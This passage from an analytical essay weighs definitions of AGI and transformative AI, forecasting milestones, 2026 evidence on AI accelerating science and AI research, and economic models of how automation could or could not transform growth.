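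A narrow milestone is easier to connect to things people can measure. The group at first relied on METR's time horizon, but admitted that it didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In 2026 it added AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used three numbers for uplift, and critics can say which of them they think is wrong. He estimated that uplift was about 2 and would be about 20 for an automated coder, and he assumed that uplift minus 1, the gain from using AI, doubles every five months. On these numbers, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

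All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Narrower milestones also help forecasters find exactly where they disagree. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year. His colleague Eli Lifland thought the tasks would need to be 125 years long. AI Futures Project explains that they differed over how reliable the system had to be and how to count the time when many people work on a task in parallel. Two people arguing about "AGI" might never have discovered these differences. A commenter in the forum discussion of Toner's essay, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, adds that specific terms make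 it easier to show that a theory is false.

But some vagueness remains. A reader of the group's forecasts objected that no company faces the choice between its engineers and its AI. Losing the engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to a manageable setback, and it isn't clear where on that range the milestone lies. The group accepted the criticism but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. That would be easier to observe, but a change in the price of AI could change the result even if AI's abilities stayed the same. A narrower milestone also doesn't guarantee a firmer forecast. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one assumption in the group's earlier model could move the forecast arrival of the automated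 coder from 2028 to 2049.

Another drawback of a narrow milestone is that it matters to most people only if it leads to something else. An automated coder would change a nurse's life only if faster coding led to much faster AI research, and that research led to machines that affected hospitals. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would go only one and a half times as fast. Supporters of the milestone expect a much larger effect, partly because AI would improve at the other tasks too, but they need to argue for that effect as well as define the milestone.

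A list of milestones can also leave out the development that turns out to matter. A government watching only for an automated coder could miss a transformation caused by surveillance or autonomous weapons, both of which Karnofsky's broader term covers.

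## Whether AI could transform the world without being general

If surveillance systems or autonomous weapons transformed the world, they would do so without being general. The definitions allow AI to be both general and transformative, or only one of the two, as four hypothetical cases show.

| | Transforms the world | Does not transform it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Firms and laboratories run a billion copies of an AI that can do any thinking an educated adult can do, and the world economy starts to double every three years. | The same AI exists, but customers prefer people, regulators insist on a human signature, and the economy grows as it did before. |
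| Not general | An AI that can only design proteins leads to crops that need no fertiliser, cures for most diseases and microbes that make cheap fuel. Within forty years, hardly anyone lives as their grandparents did. | An AI reads handwritten addresses for a post office. |

All four cases are coherent, so neither term implies the other, but we can't infer from this how likely each case is. The post office's machine resembles nearly all the AI people have used. Most people who forecast AGI have the billion copies in mind. Whether general AI could leave the economy largely unchanged depends on how economies absorb technology. The protein designer is the test case for whether AI could transform the world without being general.

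A narrow system would have to be powerful enough to transform the world and do so before general AI arrived. If a protein-design system needed forty years and somebody built AGI after ten, historians would probably give AGI most of the credit. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore think a transformation by narrow AI is less likely, even if they don't doubt what narrow AI could do.

### Narrow routes to a transformation

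One way a narrow AI could transform the world is by automating science in a few fields, since some inventions matter far beyond the field they come from. The Haber–Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, came out of chemistry, and a large part of the world's population now depends on it for food. An AI that was brilliant at chemistry and useless at everything else might find several processes as important. But Haber–Bosch was only one of a cluster of inventions, along with engines, electricity and modern medicine, so a single field would have to be unusually central to bring about a whole transition. Biology is perhaps the best candidate, since it bears on food, disease and ageing.

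AI might instead speed up one decisive technology, such as energy production. If a country spends a tenth of its income on energy and energy becomes free, the direct gain is only that tenth, or about four years of growth at 2.5%. A transformation would have to come from things that people had never done because energy cost too much, and those are hard to predict.

The decisive technology could also be AI itself. A system that was good only at AI research might design a successor that was good at everything. A narrow system would then start the transformation, but a general one would carry it out.

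Surveillance and weapons depend least on general ability. A secret police force can monitor only as many phone calls as it has people to listen, and those people may have doubts about the regime. Software that transcribes every call and flags the disloyal ones removes both limits, and it doesn't need to run a business or prove a theorem. If such software let a government stay in power permanently, the effect on human freedom could be as large as that of the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky's 2016 definition would cover it. Autonomous weapons alone may not be enough. Like nuclear weapons, they might change only warfare, unless they gave somebody a lasting advantage or did terrible damage.

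### PASTA and the feedback argument

Karnofsky developed the science route furthest. In 2021 he described AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and named it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He didn't think the world needed AGI to change radically, and he chose a new term partly to avoid the debate about it. PASTA could be one system or many. Some systems might design experiments or write papers, others might check papers for errors, and "manager" systems might assign the work.

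His case that PASTA would be transformative rests on a feedback loop. New ideas let people make more from the same labour and materials, which makes society richer and able to pay for more research, which produces more ideas. The loop is weak at present because research needs human minds, and more spending doesn't quickly produce more of them. If AI could do the research, money could buy chips to run more AI researchers, and some of these would work on making AI researchers cheaper to run.

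Whether growth then speeds up depends on how fast good ideas run out. Suppose a society spends a fixed share of its output on automated research, and that whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles, output doubles *r* times. Each doubling of output then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes ten years and r is 2, the next takes about seven years and the one after that takes five. The doublings get shorter so quickly that output would become infinite after about 34 years, which means that something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would slow growth first. If r is 1, output doubles every ten years indefinitely. If r is a half, the doublings take 10, 20 and then 40 years, and growth fades away.

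Automating research therefore leads to ever faster growth only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, a sudden jump in the amount of research could still cause a temporary burst of growth, which might be large enough to count as a transition. The value of r is hard to measure and probably differs a lot between fields.

### Gradual automation, and generality by another name

In his exchange with Karnofsky, Vinding pointed out that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster science would go, so the speedup could be slight. He did not accept that automating all research had to bring rapid acceleration. His view has some historical support. Computers long ago took over calculations that once occupied rooms full of clerks, and the scientists moved on to other work. If machines keep taking over a few more activities each year while new ideas keep getting harder to find, the two trends might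 roughly cancel out, and nobody would notice the year in which machines took over the last activity.

But even if automation is steady, most of the acceleration can come near the end. Suppose machines take over another 2% of a research project's work every year and do their part almost instantly. After 25 years they do half the work, and the project goes twice as fast. After 45 years they do 90%, and it goes ten times as fast. This assumes that AI can speed up whatever work is left, but no AI can make a five-year clinical trial finish in a week. Vinding's objection seems strong for medicine and much weaker for mathematics and software, where researchers spend little time waiting for natural processes.

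One can also argue that PASTA is just AGI under another name. Doing all of research requires learning unfamiliar subjects, noticing when a result looks wrong and deciding which questions are worth years of effort. In his summary of Cotra's forecast, Karnofsky listed learning science from textbooks and advancing it, both as effectively as a human, among tasks that could count as the hardest humans do. A machine that could do both could probably also do routine work such as bookkeeping.

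As a possible way round this, Karnofsky suggested that people might combine many specialised systems to automate science. The collection would be general, at least for cognitive work, although none of the systems in it would be, and a collection can count as AGI under several definitions.

So the objection succeeds against full PASTA, because AI that did all of research would have nearly everything most people mean by AGI except physical skill. It doesn't succeed against partial versions, because AI that did 90% of the work in a few important fields, with people doing the rest, could speed those fields up enormously and still be far from general. If AI transforms the world through science without being general, it will probably do so this way, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about how that might happen.

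### Mathematics and other discoveries in 2026

AI can do extraordinary research while it still has large gaps elsewhere. It proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem within a few months of Epoch AI's finding that no model it tried met an employee's standard.

Unlike a chess computer, the models behind such results can do many kinds of work. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, quote Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude also drafts letters and plans holidays. If AI transforms the world before it is general, the cause may be less like the protein designer and more like a broadly trained model that is superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

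A famous proof does little by itself to change the world. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis to prove other theorems, so the proof mostly confirms what they already believed. The rate of discovery across many problems is better evidence of a transition, and Cunningham and Rush looked for changes in that rate. Their figures run to August 2026, before the autumn's proofs. They also warn that the AI agents that collected the data probably made some mistakes.

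| Field | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 |
| Software security | Flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025, 342 by early August 2026 |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers posted online in a month | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration |
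| Optimisation | Best proved bound on the cost of multiplying very large matrices | No record since 2024, and every record a human proof |

The acceleration is clearest in the number of known security flaws, but its effects on the world have been smaller than that number suggests. According to the security company VulnCheck, known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Some of the difference may be due to delay, since attackers often start to exploit a flaw months after its disclosure.

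The count of mathematics papers is weak evidence too, because a paper can contain very little. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers from many fields and found that their number had grown fastest in AI, but they did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Solved problems are a better measure. Ben Green, a British mathematician, keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the months after his December 2025 revision, AI models settled one problem and half of another, and three researchers solved a third problem. Cunningham and Rush call the evidence from such lists weak because the numbers are so small, though the autumn's proofs have strengthened it.

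Differences in how easily people can check the answers probably explain part of the pattern. A computer can verify a formal proof or detect that a program has crashed, while a new drug needs years of trials. But this can't explain all of it, because a chess program's strength is also very easy to check and hasn't improved any faster. Cunningham and Rush were puzzled by the lack of progress on optimisation. They suggest that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that models may be better suited to some problems, or that AI companies may keep their best efficiency gains secret.

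### AI research on AI

The last possibility matters because Karnofsky's loop could close first in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its researchers use coding agents, gives some direct evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

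Success varied widely with the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The agents would look better if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and worse if researchers grew confident and handed over harder ones.

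An agent that finishes 46% of its tasks is a long way from doing research alone. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, it would succeed about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). If a person caught each failure and redid the work, the same agent could save nearly half the effort. This fits OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

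The strongest evidence that AI R&D is accelerating comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks in which a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

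If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, all of the speedup has to come from better methods. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

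Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays fixed. Tripling that rate then takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that in late 2026 AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff have informally reported about twelve times.

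OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents much less than this. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. This implies that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without, a gain of roughly 1.7 times per person. If agents made everyone ten times as productive, researchers should be willing to give up 90%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the companies and their models differ and a colleague contributes more than hours of labour. But the gap is wide enough that Cotra's tenfold estimate deserves caution, especially as it depends on a chain of several assumptions.

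Even on her figures, a tenfold gain in one input only doubled the pace of progress, and that was in a field that doesn't have to wait to recruit patients or grow crops. This is evidence against the idea that AI with large gaps in its abilities could soon transform experimental science. But such AI may already have doubled the pace of progress in one field, which is much stronger evidence for the idea, because three years earlier these systems struggled to write a working program of any length.

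### What would be evidence of a transition

A boom in mathematics would look much the same whether or not it was the start of a transition. Acceleration in fields that have little in common with mathematics would be stronger evidence of a transition. Cunningham and Rush point to a database of 66 technologies whose costs researchers tracked until 2013, which shows how fast costs fell before modern AI. A sudden improvement in batteries alone might come from one good idea, but if the costs of batteries, chemicals and machine tools all began to fall two or three times as fast at about the same time, a boom in one field could not explain it.

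It also matters whether the acceleration lasts. Cotra points out that as easy discoveries run out, AI has to help researchers more and more to keep progress at its new pace. A useful tool that doesn't improve would therefore give a field a burst of discoveries and then a slowdown. If the pace kept rising for several years without a matching rise in spending or staff, that would suggest the loop had closed.

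None of these measures would detect a transformation brought about by AI surveillance, which might leave every cost and growth rate unchanged. The signs would be political, such as a government that survived a mass protest or a mutiny because it no longer needed many soldiers or informers to obey it.

For AI to transform the world without being general, its gaps would also have to persist while the change took place. That seems doubtful where the change depends on scientific discoveries. AI research is among the fields that AI is speeding up most, and it mainly produces AI with fewer gaps. Medicine and energy will take longer to change, because inventions in those fields have to go through trials and construction before they affect anyone's life. AI may well become general, or close to it, while discoveries made by earlier, uneven systems are still waiting for approval. Surveillance is the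 most likely exception, because a government can install it with existing AI.

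## Whether general AI could leave the economy largely unchanged

A government can install surveillance software in a year, but most of an economy changes one workplace at a time. AI might therefore have the full breadth of human ability while most people's working lives stay the same. How long that could last depends largely on how much the work AI isn't doing limits the rest of the economy, and economists have a standard model of this effect.

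### What happens when some tasks become free

The model treats production as a list of tasks that all contribute to the result. Suppose a firm builds houses with ten workers, each doing one of ten equal tasks, and one of those tasks is plumbing. Machines then take over the other nine tasks and do them instantly and for free. If all ten workers become plumbers, the firm can build at most ten times as many houses, because workers still have to do the plumbing in each one.

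Real production is usually more flexible. A restaurant short of waiters can serve more of its food from a buffet. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures this flexibility. When *s* is near zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the house. When *s* is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would be enough to make output unlimited. Economists who use this model for AI generally choose a value between 0 and 1.

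If *yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and every task has the same weight, output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Start with one unit of labour on every task, so that each *yᵢ* is 1 and Y is 1 too. Then let a share *f* of the tasks become free and unlimited. Because *s* is below 1, the power (s−1)/s is negative. An unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks add nothing to the average. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1−f) units of labour. The average becomes

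(1−f) × [1/(1−f)]^((s−1)/s) = (1−f)^(1/s)

and raising this to the power s/(s−1) gives

Y = (1−f)^(1/(s−1))

Since output started at 1, this is also the number of times it has multiplied:

| Share of tasks that become free | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

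*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives an equivalent formula and uses it to argue that growth could be enormous even if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks.

Nobody knows the right value of *s*. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3, partly because most studies find that machines and labour are poor substitutes for each other. They also note that the share of American income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. The model predicts this when *s* is below 1, because something that becomes very plentiful also becomes very cheap.

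The gain also depends on how many displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At *s* = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 10 if none of them move and by 100 if they all do. As *s* approaches zero, the whole gain comes from workers moving. The table shows upper limits because not all displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. For example, bookkeepers can't all become nurses.

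Jones and Tonetti work out a case in which AI makes cognitive work unlimited and the workers it displaces stay idle. They assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income. With s = 0.3, output rises by only 18%, or about eight years of growth at 2%. This is probably the best argument that general AI could leave the economy largely unchanged, since many definitions of AGI require only cognitive ability. But the calculation assumes that unlimited thinking would not improve the other two thirds of the economy, for instance by designing better robots. And if the displaced workers all moved to other work, the formula above would give a gain of 78% from automating the same third.

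### Speed, and the last few tasks

A large gain can still feel like ordinary growth if it comes slowly. A tenfold increase in output over 20 years is about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Over 50 years it is 4.7% a year, well below the rate China sustained for decades. To reach the 30% a year that many writers call explosive growth, the same increase would have to happen in less than nine years. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the share of tasks it reaches.

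Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in the American private economy in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With s = 0.3, the formula gives a sixfold gain from that change, or about 2.5% a year over the 73 years. This is close to the 2.3% annual growth in labour productivity in their data. On these figures, an economy can automate most of what its people used to do and continue to grow at its usual pace.

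The estimates of automation rest on weak evidence, though. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had been half as fast, that minimum would drop to 0.1, and much of their account of past growth would no longer hold.

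The formula also shows why automating all tasks differs in kind from automating nearly all of them. As long as any share of the tasks needs people, output has a ceiling, however high. Once the economy reaches it, growth can be no faster than the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If AI can do every task, there is no such ceiling. Machines can build more machines, and output can grow as fast as the number of machines does.

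This difference may take a long time to matter. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which AI eventually automates every task and another in which 3% of tasks always need people. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two futures would be indistinguishable for about 75 years. A forecast of the next two decades usually depends more on how quickly AI automates the first 90% of tasks than on whether it can ever automate the last task.

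### What "free and unlimited" leaves out

Chips and electricity limit how much work AI can do. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added no more than nine times the input people already provide to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run no more than 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

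Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites figures that imply a much smaller number. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and the brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Chipmakers have added a lot of capacity since these estimates, and software may be more efficient than a brain. Still, the first general AI could be too scarce to have much effect on the economy, just as a perfect medicine would barely affect life expectancy if a factory could make only a thousand doses.

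Korinek and Suh make the same point about machines in general in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In one of their examples, capital and labour start out equal, and full automation only doubles output compared with no automation. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, output rises elevenfold, so a country would have to build the machines before it got most of the gain.

The supply of some inputs is hard to increase. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects that land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become more valuable compared with things that machines can make. If output depends on something that nobody can increase, growth could eventually stop. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. That seems likely for energy, but much less likely for land in central Tokyo.

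The model also leaves out the new kinds of work that people may move into.

### Whether AI reaches every task, and how soon

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do steadily harder tasks as computing improves, so the outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and output and wages can keep rising roughly as they did over the past century. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain's capacity is finite, machines will eventually be able to do all human work.

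They simulate full automation after five years and after 20, based on a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In a later summary, Korinek reports that output grows more than tenfold within 20 years while wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they recover once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

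Korinek and Suh chose the date of full automation in advance, so their results show what would follow from it but are no evidence that it will happen. The firms in their model also start using machines as soon as it is worthwhile. Korinek and Suh do describe one way a general AI might change the economy much less. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages would keep growing. In the formula, a law that kept a tenth of all tasks for people would limit output just as a technical obstacle would.

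Restrepo distinguishes AGI from transformative AI. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with enough computing power, but some work may not be worth automating even when AI can do it. Replacing a potter, for example, might take so much computing power that fusion research would be a better use of it. AGI could then exist for a long time, or even forever, without anyone automating pottery.

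Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, is necessary for growth. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. He proves that if computing power keeps expanding, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and output then grows at least as fast as computing power. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, so large parts of the job market could look familiar.

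People in those jobs would still live in a transformed economy. A worker's pay could never exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, so wages would stop rising with output, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. This seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but his pre-AGI economy has no computing power at all, so workers could be better off than in that economy and still worse off than they are today.

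His proofs concern the distant future and give no dates. He thinks the transition depends on whether computing power or knowledge of how to automate each task is scarce. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computers are plentiful but the methods are lacking, each breakthrough can automate a task almost immediately, and the people who did it may lose much of their income. An economy could therefore appear largely unchanged just after AGI arrives because there isn't yet enough hardware to run it widely.

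Jones and Tonetti try to give dates. Their model includes a feedback loop between automation and new ideas, like Karnofsky's, and they start it from two speeds. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

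They attribute the slow start to "weak links", the tasks that hold output back because people still do them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite illustration, that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links could make harm come sooner than the benefits, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI superhuman at programming might barely raise growth but still help a criminal bring down the financial system.

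### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, starts with thousands of years of economic history. More people produced more ideas, which let the economy support still more people, and growth gradually sped up. This acceleration ended around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can replace workers, the loop Karnofsky described could speed up growth again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI was developed.

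Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They add some arithmetic to Davidson's argument. Suppose that doubling the number of machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling research effort multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, as one influential estimate for the United States implies. Growth then keeps accelerating as long as

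β + 0.32 > 1

so β has to be above 0.68. If twice as many machines and AI workers could simply run a second copy of the economy, β would be 1, so there is a good deal of room for things to go less well than that.

They also find that growth could pass 30% without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. In an economy that saves 20% of its income, each worker could cost at most about $15,000. This happens to match their estimate of what the necessary hardware and electricity would cost at 2023 prices, if software could match the brain's efficiency. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls well short of 30%. A worker that also needed a robot body would be far too expensive as well, since industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. However, the price of computing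 was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in less than a decade.

The two camps disagree less about theory than their headline conclusions suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that energy, land, regulation or slow automation could prevent an explosion. They differ mainly in how quickly they expect the remaining human tasks to be automated.

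Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti's model makes AI's economic effects look slower than they will be. In the model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because fixing those would be most profitable. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Its forecast is growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of the paper it discusses.

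Coey's point about research aimed at bottlenecks seems the most damaging, because weak links matter only while they stay weak. If nursing held back a very rich economy, the reward for a machine that could nurse would be immense. But Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. A large reward also doesn't guarantee an invention, as decades of work on fusion power have shown.

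Neither side's model leaves the economy unchanged for long once people use an AI that can do all work, including physical work, at a low cost. An AI that was general only in its thinking might have a much smaller effect, at least until it helped produce good robots. The remaining possibility is that people have a general AI but don't use it much.

### Able but unused

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, treat ability and use as separate numbers. In one of their scenarios for 2030, AI can help with or take over 30% of the economy's tasks, but firms use it only 40% of the time when those tasks come up. Each use cuts the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale they use. Since labour receives 60% of income, the gain in productivity is roughly

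0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

The gain from the same AI would be about 8% if firms used it whenever they could, and zero if they never used it, however capable it was.

Cost is the most obvious reason not to use a capable system, but probably the least lasting, because the price of computing has fallen so fast. Regulation could last longer. A hospital may have to employ a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis, even if the doctor never finds an error. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules could hold back growth worldwide for decades, because any country that relaxed them would gain so much. They cite Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The comparison fits software, which is easy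 to copy, better than it fits a rule about who may operate on patients in a particular country, because inspectors can check a hospital much more easily than they can search every ship.

Trust matters too, though Restrepo suspects that people overrate its importance. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch, and most surely wouldn't. But in his example, the result matters much more than who provides it. Who performs matters more in sport, and few people would watch a football league played by robots merely because the passing was better.

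Firms may also need to reorganise before AI is much use to them. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a company as a network of processes that feed into one another. If an insurer's AI assesses claims in seconds but a committee still approves payments once a week, customers wait almost as long as before. Redesigning the network takes experienced people away from their normal work, so it costs money well before it saves any. The *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a related argument that companies have designed their routines so that hard problems seldom come up, because people who could solve them were scarce. Genius-level AI would therefore have little to do until managers changed the routines.

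Companies might reorganise around AI faster than they did around electricity and computing, because AI could do some of the redesigning. New companies also have no old routines to replace, so if incumbents are slow, a start-up built around AI should be able to undercut them.

Robots are different because the delay is partly due to limited ability. Even with a good design, somebody has to build millions of them. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, so they don't extend it beyond 2030.

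### What the evidence from 2026 supports

By late 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share was above 60%. These shares count a bakery with three employees the same as a bank, and a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its accounting over to AI. They are therefore good evidence that use was far from universal, but little evidence of how much work AI was doing.

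*The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 37% reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This suggests that many companies had adopted AI without getting much out of it. But the survey relies on companies' own judgment of what caused a change in profit, and the share would stay flat even if the effect doubled at every company that already had one. AI can also produce gains that don't show up in profit. If every law firm uses AI to halve its costs and competition then halves its fees, clients benefit and profits may hardly move.

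The evidence on jobs looks more dramatic. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

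The report names AI as a possible cause, and the pattern fits, since AI is better at office work than at manual work. However, comparing employment with an old trend can't show why the two diverged. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. The decline also began when AI could do little office work unaided. Even if AI caused the whole gap, 1.5 million jobs is less than 1% of the American labour force. Losing them would be serious for the people affected, but most office work would remain.

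One explanation for these modest effects is that AI is already general enough to transform the economy, but firms are slow to use it. The Census Bureau's figures give this some support, because three quarters of businesses don't use AI. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, Narayanan may be right that today's models could transform the economy without improving. Another explanation is that AI still can't do most jobs. If that is the main obstacle, the economy will change only when the models improve.

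AI companies have strong reasons to use their own models and few old routines to protect, so if adoption were the only obstacle, they should already need few people. Yet OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the tasks its researchers give them, and people still direct the work. Start-ups should also be able to use a reasonably priced general AI to take business from slower rivals, for example by opening an accounting firm with no accountants. But the AI that ran a shop in San Francisco lost money.

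Slow adoption is clearly part of the explanation, but it can't account for what happens where adoption is fast. The lack of major economic change in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a truly general AI would leave the economy largely unchanged, because there was probably no such AI to observe. It is also weak evidence that change will stay slow. Korinek and colleagues compare a future in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 with one in which growth reaches 15% a year and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. Nearly all of the difference appears after 2027. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% with only a little more automation.

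## Tests of general ability and the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

Some people think that a general AI existed by late 2026. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was largely about how to tell whether an AI is general, a problem that forecasters had tried to solve years earlier. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, replaces the vague idea of general AI with a list of exact conditions. About 1,800 people have made predictions on it.

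### Four criteria, one of them a video game

To count as "weakly general", a single AI system must be able to do four things that the question considers easy for a typical college-educated person:

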